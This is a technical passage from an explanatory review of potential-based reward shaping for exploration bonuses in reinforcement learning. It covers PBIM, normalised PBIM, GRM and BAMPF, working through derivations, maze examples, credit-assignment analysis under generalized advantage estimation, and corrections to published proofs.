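Writing out $U_0$ as a sum, its last term is exactly $F_{N-1}$, which cancels against $U_{N-1}$. The complete rule is $F'_t = F_t$ for every step before the last, and on the last step

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

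So the agent gets its bonus as usual until the last step. At that step it gets no bonus, and PBIM deducts everything it has received. The exponent $n+1-N$ is negative, so each deduction exceeds the bonus it cancels. This is necessary because discounting makes a late deduction count for less than an early payment. In the example the last reward is

$$-\left(\frac{1}{0.9^3} + \frac{0.5}{0.9^2} + \frac{0.25}{0.9}\right) = -(1.372 + 0.617 + 0.278) = -2.267$$

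The discounted value of the three bonuses is $1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 = 1.6525$, and the discounted deduction is $0.729 \times 2.267 = 1.6525$. Neither calculation includes the last bonus of 0.125.

One can think of the bonus as a loan with an interest rate of $1/\gamma - 1$ per step, or 11.1% in this case. Let $B_t$ be the amount outstanding when the agent arrives at step $t$, starting from $B_0 = 0$. After each step before the last, the program adds the new bonus and divides by $\gamma$:

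$$B_{t+1} = \frac{B_t + F_t}{\gamma}$$

The balance goes from 0 to 1.111, 1.790 and 2.267, and is subtracted from the agent's reward on the last step. An implementation therefore needs to store only this one extra number per episode. Forbes and colleagues contrast this with a method for tuning the bonus's scaling factor automatically, which needs more settings, a modified network and additional optimisation steps. The balance can become enormous in long episodes when $\gamma$ is noticeably below 1, which is a practical problem in long games.

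The exponents differ between the papers. Forbes and Roberts (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)*, put the deduction at step $N$ and use the exponent $n - N$. The rule is the same, but they number the steps from 0 to $N$, so their episode has one more step.

### Why the total is zero, and why that protects every choice

The zero total holds for any bonuses whatsoever. Add up the converted rewards over an episode:

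$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tF'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{N-2}\gamma^tF_t - \gamma^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

In the second term, the powers of $\gamma$ combine to $\gamma^n$, so the two sums are identical and the result is zero. The proof doesn't use averages or any property of the environment, and it holds for any policy.

A zero total means that no policy gains anything from the bonus over a full episode. But the agent also makes choices halfway through, when it has already received some of the bonus. For those we need the boundary condition at step $t$, where the left side is

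$$\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t = -\frac{U_0}{\gamma^t} + U_t = -\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\,n-t}F_n = -B_t$$

At step $t$, the return from the remaining converted rewards is exactly the negative of the outstanding balance. Any bonus the agent collects from here on will also be subtracted later. The balance comes from bonuses collected before step $t$, and no action available now can reduce it. It lowers every action's Q-value by the same amount, so the actions' ranking doesn't change.

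The balance $B_t$ also gives a more intuitive potential for PBIM. For any $c$ that is constant within an episode, adding $c/\gamma^t$ to the potential at each step $t$ leaves the rewards unchanged, because the additions cancel in $\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$. With $c = U_0$, the potential $-U_t$ becomes $B_t$ and the final potential becomes zero, which also satisfies Grześ's rule. So PBIM is equivalent to shaping with a potential equal to the undeducted bonus so far, which, unlike $U_t$, depends only on the past.

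In the first episode in the maze, the count bonus on the direct route was 1 for each of three new cells. PBIM changes these bonuses to 1, 1 and −2.346. On the route through the dead end, the PBIM bonuses are 1, 1, 0.707, 1 and −4.880. The discounted bonuses on each route now sum to zero, so the detour no longer earns an extra 1.15 in bonus. The routes differ only in task return, which is 0.81 for the direct route and 0.66 for the detour.

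The same thing happens to the agent that waits beside the goal. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.995$, wasting two steps gave a return of 1.0067 instead of 1. After the conversion, the bonus for waiting cancels and only the delay affects the return, which becomes $0.995^2 = 0.990$.

### Bonuses that depend on later actions

The argument about choices halfway through an episode assumed that the agent can't change the bonuses it has already received. Forbes and colleagues make this their only assumption about the bonus, requiring that $F_t$ not depend on any action after step $t$. They call such a bonus *future-agnostic*. It may depend on the action at step $t$ and on everything before it.

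Most exploration bonuses qualify. A visit count includes only visits that have happened. ICM compares a prediction with the agent's next observation, which the current action produces. RND is slightly less obvious because later observations continue to train its network, but that training changes only later bonuses, not those the agent has already received.

The assumption matters even though the total is zero without it. Suppose an episode has two steps and $\gamma = 0.9$. At the second step, the agent can go left for a task reward of 1 or right for nothing. The bonus for the *first* step is 1 if the agent later goes left and 0 if it goes right. If it goes left, PBIM must deduct $1/0.9 = 1.11$ at the second step. At that step, going left is therefore worth $1 - 1.11 = -0.11$ and going right is worth 0, so an agent that compares future rewards goes right.

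Over the whole episode, though, going left gives $1 + 0.9 \times (-0.11) = 0.9$ and going right gives 0. The bonus and its deduction cancel, but at the second step only the deduction is still to come. Most reinforcement learning algorithms compare actions by the reward that follows them, so for these algorithms the boundary condition must hold at every step, not just the first.

Forbes and colleagues name *empowerment* as the key exception among existing bonuses. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over where it will end up. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of $K$ actions and the state that follows them, where mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to estimate it from images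 with neural networks. If actions have deterministic outcomes, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $K$ steps. In the maze with $K = 1$, the agent at J can reach S, C or D, or stay at J by walking into the northern wall. These four outcomes give an empowerment of 2 bits. At D there are two outcomes, so empowerment is 1 bit.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) emphasises that empowerment concerns the actions an agent *could* take, and that the action probabilities that give the maximum are not the ones the agent follows. Empowerment at J is 2 bits wherever the agent goes next. Forbes and colleagues therefore describe the definition too broadly when they say that empowerment values a state partly on the basis of future actions, from which they conclude that PBIM cannot guarantee policy invariance for most bonuses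 of this kind.

If the rules for how the environment responds are fixed, exact empowerment depends only on the state. A bonus equal to the empowerment of the state just entered would therefore be future-agnostic. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes empowerment as a potential function. The future-agnostic assumption fails for an estimate that uses the agent's actual behaviour. For example, a bonus for step $t$ might depend on how well the state at step $t+K$ reveals the $K$ actions in between, and the agent can change that bonus by changing those actions. Whether PBIM applies thus depends on how the designer computes the bonus as well as on what it is supposed to measure.

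### Subtracting the average bonus

Policy invariance doesn't constrain what the agent learns early in training, and plain PBIM can mislead it at first. Because exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, PBIM gives a series of positive rewards followed by one large negative reward, and the agent may learn that states early in an episode are good and late ones are bad. The opposite is often true in tasks where the agent has to explore to reach a distant goal.

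In the maze, when the agent first takes the direct route, stepping into the goal gives a task reward of 1 and a PBIM deduction of 2.346, for a combined reward of −1.346. A learner that starts with every estimate at zero will therefore at first lower its estimate for the one move that completes the task. Ending the episode elsewhere also brings a deduction, but the agent has to learn this separately.

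Forbes and colleagues propose *normalised PBIM* to reduce the problem. It subtracts the average bonus from earlier training, $\bar F$, before the agent receives anything:

$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t - \bar F & \text{if } t < N-1 \\[4pt] -\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}\big(F_n - \bar F\big) & \text{if } t = N-1\end{cases}$$

The agent now gets a positive reward only when a step is more novel than average. Positive and negative rewards partly cancel during the episode, so the last step has a smaller total left to cancel.

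Normalised PBIM is PBIM with $F_t - \bar F$ as the bonus, so the guarantee carries over without a new proof. This difference is also future-agnostic, as long as $\bar F$ comes from past data. Without the correction at the final step, subtracting a constant at every step would penalise the agent for each step it takes, which could change the optimal policy in a task where its actions determine the length of the episode.

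Forbes and colleagues describe $\bar F$ in their first paper as a running mean over the parallel copies of the environment within one training epoch. They used a cumulative average since the start of training for the DoorKey runs in their later paper. Either average preserves policy invariance if the last step cancels the amounts the agent actually received, though the choice may affect learning.

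Forbes and colleagues also state that normalisation gives every step, including the last, an expected bonus of zero. This is true if the average bonus is the same at each step, but only approximate if bonuses tend to fall during an episode, as in the four-step example. If every episode had bonuses of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the overall mean would be 0.469, and normalised PBIM would give rewards of 0.531, 0.031, −0.219 and −0.524. The last reward is much closer to zero than the −2.267 without normalisation, but it is still negative in every episode. The early surpluses outweigh the later shortfalls, partly because they are divided by the discount factor more times.

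### GRM chooses when to make each deduction

PBIM makes all its deductions on the last step, but nothing in the argument requires this. GRM lets the designer decide when to deduct each bonus. The schedule is a *matching function* $m_{t,t'}$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of the bonus from step $t'$ to deduct at step $t$. The converted reward is

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i$$

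The factor $\gamma^{i-t}$ is the interest that has built up since step $i$.

A valid matching function has to meet two conditions. It must be *fully matching*, which means that the fractions for each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode:

$$\sum_{j=t'}^{N-1} m_{j,t'} = 1 \quad\text{for every } t'$$

It must also be future-agnostic, meaning that $m_{t,t'} = 0$ whenever $t' > t$, so GRM cannot deduct a bonus before the agent has received it. The bonus itself must also be future-agnostic, as in PBIM.

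The proof is easiest with the outstanding balance. A bonus from step $i$ now contributes only the part that GRM has not yet deducted:

$$B_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}F_i\Big(1 - \sum_{j=i}^{t-1}m_{j,i}\Big)$$

The converted reward $F'_t$ equals $\gamma B_{t+1} - B_t$, because the new bonus $F_t$ enters the balance with the fraction $1 - m_{t,t}$ and each older bonus loses the fraction $m_{t,i}$. The balance is therefore a potential for the converted reward. It is zero at the start, because there are no bonuses yet, and zero at the end, because the matching function has accounted for all of them. The total converted reward over the episode is therefore zero, and the total from step $t$ onwards is $-B_t$, which the agent's current action cannot change. Forbes and colleagues prove the same result with a longer expression for the potential, which includes $U_t$ and simplifies to $B_t$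 if the final potential is zero.

At one extreme, $m_{t,t} = 1$ at every step and all other entries are zero, so GRM deducts each bonus when the agent would receive it and the converted reward is always zero. This preserves the optimal policies but removes all the guidance. At the other extreme, GRM makes every deduction at step $N-1$, and the formula becomes PBIM.

Between these extremes Forbes and colleagues define a family with a single setting, the delay $D$. GRM deducts each bonus $D$ steps after the agent receives it, or on the last step if the episode ends sooner:

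$$m_{t,t'} = 1 \;\text{ when }\; t = \min(t'+D,\; N-1), \quad\text{and } 0 \text{ at every other step}$$

The published definition lists the two situations separately, and it assigns to the last step only the bonuses with $t' > N-D$, where it should have $t' \ge N-D$. Taken literally, that would leave the bonus from step $N-D$ without a deduction and break the first condition. Forbes and colleagues' formula for the rewards themselves, which they used in their experiments, is correct. For a delay between 1 and $N-1$ it amounts to

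$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{if } t < D \text{ and } t < N-1 \\ F_t - \gamma^{-D}F_{t-D} & \text{if } D \le t < N-1 \\[4pt] -\displaystyle\sum_{n=N-1-D}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n & \text{if } t = N-1\end{cases}$$

A delay of 0 gives no bonus, and any delay of at least $N-1$ gives PBIM. With $D = 1$, the agent in the example receives 1 at the first step. At the second step it receives a bonus of 0.5 and loses $1/0.9$, for a net reward of −0.611. The net reward is $0.25 - 0.5/0.9 = -0.306$ at the third step and $-0.25/0.9 = -0.278$ at the last. After discounting, the four rewards are 1, −0.55, −0.2475 and −0.2025, which add up to zero. The table compares the schemes.

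| Step | Original bonus | PBIM | Normalised PBIM | GRM, $D=1$ | GRM, $D=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.031 | −0.611 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.219 | −0.306 | −0.985 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −2.267 | −0.524 | −0.278 | −0.895 |
| **Discounted total** | **1.744** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

With a delay of one step, the potential is the previous bonus divided by $\gamma$, except at the start and end of the episode, where it is zero. (The paper prints the current bonus divided by $\gamma$, which is another indexing error.) This makes GRM similar to the shaping of Devlin and Kudenko. When the agent reaches a novel place, its potential rises by an amount that depends on the novelty, and at the next step it loses that amount.

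The agent therefore receives a positive reward only when the new bonus is larger than the previous one divided by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent watching a noisy television that gives a constant bonus of 1 receives a first reward of 1 and then $1 - 1/0.9 = -0.111$ at each later step. PBIM would keep giving it 1 per step until the episode ended. The discounted total is zero either way, but the two schedules will affect a learner quite differently if it has not yet discovered the final deduction.

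A longer delay requires a little more memory, since the program must store the last $D$ bonuses. Forbes and colleagues tested $D = 1$ and $D = 10$, each with and without normalisation. Normalisation works as it does for PBIM, by subtracting the average and then applying the matching function to the result.

The definition also allows GRM to split a deduction between several steps, although none of the tested versions does so. If it deducts half of each bonus after one step and the other half on the last step, the rewards in the example become 1, −0.056, −0.028 and −1.272, halfway between those for $D = 1$ and PBIM. Any weighted average of two valid matching functions is also valid, so a designer could spread the deductions as evenly or unevenly as seems useful.

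### How general is GRM?

The claim by Forbes and colleagues that GRM covers all potential-based rewards that meet the boundary condition is false as stated. They argue that, for any such reward, one can find a bonus and a matching function that produce it. Bahrpeyma repeats the claim in a 2026 review.

The hand-made potential in the five-cell maze is a counterexample. Its shaping rewards added up to −1.00 on both routes, but GRM rewards always add up to zero, so no choice of bonus and matching function can reproduce the maze's shaping rewards.

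The proof has a mistake at the last time step, $N-1$. The construction divides by $1 - m_{t,t}$, so $m_{t,t}$ must differ from 1 at every step. But GRM can deduct the bonus from step $N-1$ only at step $N-1$, so the first condition forces $m_{N-1,N-1} = 1$, and the construction divides by zero.

PBIM is still equivalent to the class of future-agnostic rewards that sum to zero on every trajectory. Given such a reward stream, PBIM keeps every reward before the last step and sets the last one to whatever makes the total zero. The last reward already has that value, so the stream comes out unchanged. PBIM alone can therefore express every reward in this class.

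The gap matters little for ordinary shaping. In the maze, adding 1 to the first reward of every episode would change the rewards on the direct route to 1.8, 0.7 and −3, which have a discounted total of zero. The agent's preferences would stay the same because it gets the extra 1 whatever it does. The same fix works for any potential that depends only on the state and is zero at the end of the episode, since the starting potential can be added back at the first step. It doesn't work for every reward that meets the boundary condition, because that condition concerns averages and so also allows a total that varies randomly between episodes, as long as the agent's actions don't affect it.

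So GRM's advantage over PBIM is that it offers more options for a given bonus, not that it could produce a wider range of rewards if the bonus were freely chosen. A designer usually starts with a particular bonus, such as RND. PBIM turns it into exactly one reward stream, while GRM offers many, which differ in how long the agent keeps each bonus reward. Forbes and colleagues give no general rule for choosing among them, and note that finding a good potential has always been difficult in reward shaping.

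## If the rewritten bonus sums to zero, how can it still guide exploration?

A bonus that totals zero under every policy can still guide exploration because policy invariance concerns exact long-run returns, and an agent in training has only rough estimates of them. If a bonus reaches those estimates before the deduction that cancels it, it changes what the agent tries next.

### A fixed potential acts as a first guess

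The same question arises for ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, and Wiewiora answered it by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The other receives no shaping reward, but its initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$. Given the same experiences, each update changes both agents' Q-values by the same amount.

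In the five-cell maze, the potential is 2 at J and 5 at the dead end, D. The shaped agent starts with all Q-values at zero and receives 2.5 for stepping south from J to D. The other agent receives nothing for this step, but its Q-values start at 2 for each action at J and 5 for each action at D. Q-learning compares the discounted value of D, $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, with the old estimate of 2, so the difference is also 2.5. The two agents' Q-values continue to differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses by the differences between Q-values, such as greedy choice, ε-greedy or softmax, gives both agents the same behaviour.

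So a fixed potential guides exploration the way initial Q-values do, until experience replaces them. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in goal-reaching tasks, an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, it needs only polynomial time.

A good potential can also fail because of the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the first update to a Q-value raises it only if the combined reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the common starting value. Even with the optimal value function as the potential, agents in a 25-by-25 gridworld that started from 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps,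 while agents that started from zero learned quickly. If the starting value is too high, the first update lowers the Q-value of even the right action, and the agent has to try all the others. If it is too low, the update can raise the Q-value of a wrong action, and the agent repeats it.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict. They don't hold for exploration bonuses, whose potentials change during training. Suppose the potential of the dead end has dropped from 5 to 1 by the time the agent first steps south. The shaping reward is now $0.9 \times 1 - 2 = -1.1$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the shaped agent's estimate for going south falls from 0 to −0.55, below the other actions at J, so it will now avoid the dead end. The agent with the initialised table still has the old value of 5 at D, so its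 estimate for going south rises from 2 to 3.25, above the other actions, and it will go back to the dead end.

Devlin and Kudenko proved that, in general, no initial table of values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential. In a single-agent problem that meets the usual conditions for convergence, the difference between the two methods is temporary and affects only exploration. A changing potential can therefore keep guiding an agent long after the effect of initial values would have faded, as a novelty bonus should.

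### The reward horizon

Forbes and colleagues use the *reward horizon* to explain how PBIM guides the agent. The term comes from Adam Laud's *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which describes it as the number of decisions an agent must make before it experiences accurate feedback. More formally, a problem has a reward horizon of $H$ if an action that looks nearly optimal over the next $H$ steps is, with high probability, also nearly optimal over the whole problem. This condition must hold in every state that some near-optimal policy visits.

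PBIM's deduction comes so late that an agent in a long episode receives the bonus many times before its estimates reflect the deduction. The agent therefore follows the bonus at first and stops once it learns that the bonus is worthless in the long run. By then, it may have found the task reward.

This is the opposite of Laud's advice. He wanted shaping to shorten the horizon, and his ideal shaping reward, the value of the state reached minus the value of the state left, reduces it to a single step. Laud and DeJong (2003) explain in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that long delays make learning harder because the number of states and rewards that might be relevant to a decision grows exponentially with the delay. Forbes and colleagues want the agent to take a long time to learn that the bonus is futile, but hope that it learns everything else sooner.

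The two can't be fully separated, though. Without any bonus, an agent at J in the maze needs to look only two steps ahead to see that east leads to the goal. With PBIM's version of the count bonus in the first episode, stepping east and then into the goal is worth $1 + 0.9 \times (1 - 2.346) = -0.21$ over two steps, while stepping into either new cell and returning to J is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.707 = 1.64$. Looking two steps ahead no longer shows the agent that east is better than south, because the best short plan is to wander and postpone the deduction. In Laud's sense, PBIM has lengthened the horizon of the whole problem. That may be acceptable in a task where the agent would otherwise see no reward at all, but it isn't worthwhile in an easy task.

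Forbes and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that in a simple environment the agent may learn about the deduction before it has solved the task and so start to ignore the bonus too early. They give this as the reason PBIM learned more slowly than the unconverted bonus in the easiest of their DoorKey settings.

### How much credit does a bonus earn?

The reward horizon gives a direction (longer delays mean more guidance) but no amounts. For one common family of algorithms the amount is easy to calculate. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a way to decide how much credit each action deserves, and programs that implement PPO usually rely on it. The method starts from the gap between what the critic expected and what happened one step later:

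$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the total reward at step $t$ and $V$ is the critic's estimate of future return. The credit for the action at step $t$ adds up this gap and all later ones, with weights that shrink at each step:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The new setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the gap at the action's step counts. At 1, the critic's later estimates cancel, and the credit is the return that followed minus the critic's estimate at that step. This credit is accurate on average but very noisy, because it includes everything that happened after the action.

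Now take an untrained critic whose estimates are all zero, and a single bonus $F$ at step $t$ that GRM deducts $D$ steps later. Neither Schulman and colleagues nor Forbes and colleagues work out this case, but it follows in one line from their definitions. The deduction is $\gamma^{-D}F$ and its weight is $(\gamma\lambda)^D$, so the action that earned the bonus gets a credit of

$$F - (\gamma\lambda)^D\,\gamma^{-D}F = F\,(1-\lambda^D)$$

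The discount factor drops out, which leaves only the delay and $\lambda$:

| Delay | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D = 1$ | 10% of $F$ | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| $D = 10$ | 65% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| $D = 100$ | nearly 100% | 99% | 63% | 0 |

An unconverted bonus would earn the full $F$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a deduction one step later removes nearly all of the guidance from the first update onward, before the agent can learn that the bonus brings no net gain. With a delay of 100 steps, the converted bonus is almost indistinguishable from the original. The same fraction of credit survives for earlier actions that led the agent towards the bonus, although their credit is smaller by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ for each step in between. PBIM behaves like a delay equal to the number of steps left in the episode, so a bonus near the end of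 an episode gives less guidance than one near the start.

Schulman and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, so the first three columns of the table cover the practical range. Even in the last column, where $\lambda = 1$, some guidance can remain, because PPO usually learns from fixed-length stretches of experience and relies on the critic for everything after a stretch ends. A deduction that falls in a later stretch therefore doesn't count directly against the action.

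Schulman and colleagues also interpret their method as reward shaping, which shows where the guidance comes from. The gap $\delta_t$ is the reward plus a potential-based term whose potential is the critic's estimate. Summed with the usual discount factor $\gamma$, these terms telescope. Schulman and colleagues deliberately discount more steeply, by $\gamma\lambda$, so the terms no longer cancel. If the critic is good, most of an action's effect shows up in the first gap, and anything much later than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps is mostly noise that can be cut off. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the cutoff is at about 17 steps.

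A converted bonus sums to zero at the discount factor $\gamma$, but the learner adds up rewards at $\gamma\lambda$, so deductions far beyond the cutoff hardly count. The resulting guidance is a statistical bias, an average error in the direction of learning that more data would not remove if the critic stayed the same. Schulman and colleagues generally want less bias because it can make an algorithm settle on a poor policy, whereas PBIM and GRM use it to guide exploration.

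### The guidance fades as the critic learns

Suppose the critic has learned about the deductions perfectly. Its estimate for the bonus part of the return is then minus the outstanding balance, $V_t = -B_t$. Since the converted reward is $\gamma B_{t+1} - B_t$, the gap is

$$\delta_t = (\gamma B_{t+1} - B_t) - \gamma B_{t+1} + B_t = 0$$

Once the critic has fully learned the pending deductions, earning a bonus of $F$ brings no credit, whatever the delay or the value of $\lambda$, because the critic lowers its estimate of future reward by exactly the amount the agent has just received. Only the task reward then affects the policy. Until that point, the credit shrinks in proportion to how much the critic has learned. If it has learned half of every pending deduction, so that $V_t = -B_t/2$, the credit is half of $F(1-\lambda^D)$, or 20% of the bonus for a delay of $D = 10$ at $\lambda = 0.95$.

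This assumes the critic can determine the size of the balance. A critic that observes only the current cell can at best learn the average balance there, so an unusually large bonus still earns some credit. The balances also change as novelty declines, so the critic must keep updating its estimates. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between an adaptive reward's rate of change and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem in the field.

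### Other actions take the blame

The deduction also penalizes actions that did not cause it. Take $D = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ again, with an untrained critic. The action that earns the bonus gets a credit of $0.40F$. The next action gets $-0.64F$, because its future includes the deduction but not the bonus. The penalty grows with each step, reaching $-1.11F$ for the action at the moment of the deduction. The penalties for these ten actions total about $-8.5F$, more than twenty times the size of the credit.

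Most of this blame cancels out on average. When the agent chooses one of those ten actions, it has already received the bonus and the deduction will come at a fixed time, so every action it could pick gets the same blame. Schulman and colleagues prove that adding a term that doesn't depend on the choice of action has no average effect on the direction in which the policy moves. The blame still adds noise, so the agent needs more experience to detect the useful part of the signal.

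The cancellation fails when an action can change the time of the deduction, as it can with PBIM. At step $t$ the agent carries a balance $B_t$, and the untrained critic's blame for that balance is

$$-\lambda^{N-1-t}\,B_t$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final deduction counts in full against an action that ends the episode immediately, but only 36% of it counts against an action taken 20 steps before the end. Until the critic has learned about deductions, PBIM therefore discourages the agent from finishing, which is harmful when finishing is the task. Normalisation weakens this effect because it keeps the balance closer to zero. GRM with a fixed delay has a milder version of this problem, since ending the episode brings forward only the deductions from the last $D$ steps.

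Q-learning does no such averaging. Each update uses the reward from a single step, so even with a delay of 1, the action that earns a bonus initially receives all of it, and the action taken at the deduction receives the full deduction. The deduction lowers that action's Q-value relative to untried actions in the same state. The agent may then try those instead, which is a kind of exploration unrelated to novelty.

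### What a delay of one step rewards

With $D = 1$, a steady bonus turns into a small penalty, as it did for the agent watching the noisy television. Forbes and colleagues treat this as the typical case, because neighbouring states often have similar bonuses. If the bonus stays at $F$, the converted reward is

$$F - \frac{F}{\gamma} = -\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,F$$

The agent gains reward when it enters a more novel region, then receives a small penalty for each step it stays there. This penalty is largest where the bonus is highest. Müller and Kudenko show that the same effect occurs under any positive potential. A small increase in potential still brings a negative shaping reward unless it exceeds $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ times the current potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 1% of the potential.

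Normalisation subtracts the average bonus $\bar F$ before the conversion, which changes the steady reward to

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,(\bar F - F)$$

The penalty in novel regions shrinks, but the agent now receives a small positive reward for staying in regions where the bonus is below average. Here are the rewards for an environment with a familiar region, where the bonus is 0.1, and a novel region, where it is 1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the average bonus is 0.5.

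| Move | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the familiar region | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Enter the novel region | +0.899 | +0.904 |
| Stay in the novel region | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Return to the familiar region | −0.910 | −0.905 |

The rewards for crossing between the regions are much larger than the rest, and they encourage exploration. But an agent deep inside the familiar region may go many steps without crossing, and until then the bonus gives it only the small steady reward. With normalisation, that reward encourages the agent to stay where nothing is new. Forbes and colleagues say this is why the normalised version learns slowly at a discount factor of 0.99, where a distant crossing counts for less.

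They also say that normalisation cuts the penalty in novel regions by an order of magnitude, but this holds only where the bonus is within about 10% of its average. In the example, the penalty only halves. Their explanation for the unnormalised version is weaker still. They expect it to do worse at high discount factors because of the steady penalty, but the penalty per step falls by half when the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.995. Over an endless stay, the penalty adds up to $-F/\gamma$, which is almost the same in both cases. If a higher discount factor does hurt this version, the size of the penalty can't be the whole reason.

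## Can the potential be defined over what the agent has seen or learned?

PBIM and GRM start with an existing bonus and compute what to subtract from it. A designer can instead choose a potential that measures how much the agent has seen or learned, and reward the agent for changes in that measure. The reward then has the potential-based form from the outset. Whether it preserves the optimal policies depends on how the potential behaves during training, and especially on its value when an episode ends.

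### Learning as one long decision problem

Lidayan and colleagues treat all of training as a single decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state consists of the agent's current situation and the full history of states, actions and rewards. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a probability for each possible one and updates these probabilities as the history grows. A rule for acting in this larger problem is a learning algorithm, because it chooses each action using everything the agent has experienced. The best such rule explores as well as possible given the starting probabilities, judged by the reward it earns, including reward earned while learning.

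Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. With probability 0.1, the bush has food that gives 150 per step, and otherwise it is empty. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying on the weed forever has a return of 420, while moving to the bush and staying there whatever it holds has an expected return of only 280. An algorithm that compares fixed policies therefore never leaves the weed. But a caterpillar that tries the bush and comes back if it is empty has an expected return of 600. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common algorithms, including Q-learning, similarly ignore the value of what the agent will learn later. A bonus can make up for this missing value.

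The optimal value of a state in the larger problem splits into two parts. With $h$ for the history and $h_0$ for the history at the very start,

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing yet. A bonus for getting closer to a known goal signals this value, while bonuses for novelty or prediction error signal the value of information.

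By this definition, information can have a negative value. A caterpillar that has found the bush empty and returned to the weed can expect 420, 180 less than before it looked. If it found food in the bush, it can expect 2,845. The average over both outcomes is 62.5 above the original 600, so looking is worthwhile, but the value falls in nine cases out of ten. A potential that counts discoveries rises in every case, so it can track the value of information only roughly.

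### Paying for changes in knowledge

A BAMPF, short for BAMDP potential-based shaping function, is a reward of the form

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps of training and $\phi$ assigns a number to each history. The potential carries over from one episode to the next, whereas PBIM's outstanding balance returns to zero every time.

In the paper's simplest example, the potential is the number of distinct states visited so far. In the five-cell maze with $\gamma = 0.9$, this count starts at 1. The first step from S to J gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$, and a first step from J into either C or D gives 0.7. Returning from D to J gives $0.9 \times 3 - 3 = -0.3$, because J was already visited. Once the agent has seen all five cells, every move gives $-0.5$, so the shaping no longer affects which direction is better.

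### Guiding a search for learning algorithms

The first of the paper's two theorems concerns *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. Only the outer algorithm receives the shaping reward. Over the agent's lifetime the potentials telescope, so shaping changes every learning algorithm's expected return by the same amount, $-\phi(h_0)$, and doesn't affect which algorithm is best.

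Lidayan and colleagues also argue the converse, that no other kind of reward can guarantee this. Suppose a reward departs from the potential-based form by $\Delta$ on some step. They construct a problem in which the action taken on that step earns $\Delta/2$ less task reward than an alternative. The departure gives that action an advantage of $\Delta$, so its total reward is $\Delta/2$ higher than the alternative's.

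However, the theorem needs a condition that its statement omits. As written, the definition of a BAMPF admits every bonus, even a constant one for watching a noisy television, because PBIM's outstanding balance, with nothing deducted, is a potential that reproduces the original bonus. With that potential, the leftover term $\gamma^t\phi(h_t)$ equals the total discounted bonus so far and need not shrink to zero, but the proof drops it. If the potential is bounded, the leftover term does shrink to zero and the guarantee holds. All the potentials in the paper's experiments are bounded.

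The test used a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent has ten pulls and chooses one of two levers each time. One lever, assigned at random, pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The outer algorithm trained a neural network whose inputs were its last choice, the payout and the number of pulls left. Without shaping, the network at first tried both levers too often and only gradually stopped. Lidayan and colleagues therefore set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled the first lever that paid out, with a final potential of zero. Over ten training runs, the network learned good strategies sooner with this shaping and still converged to the optimal one.

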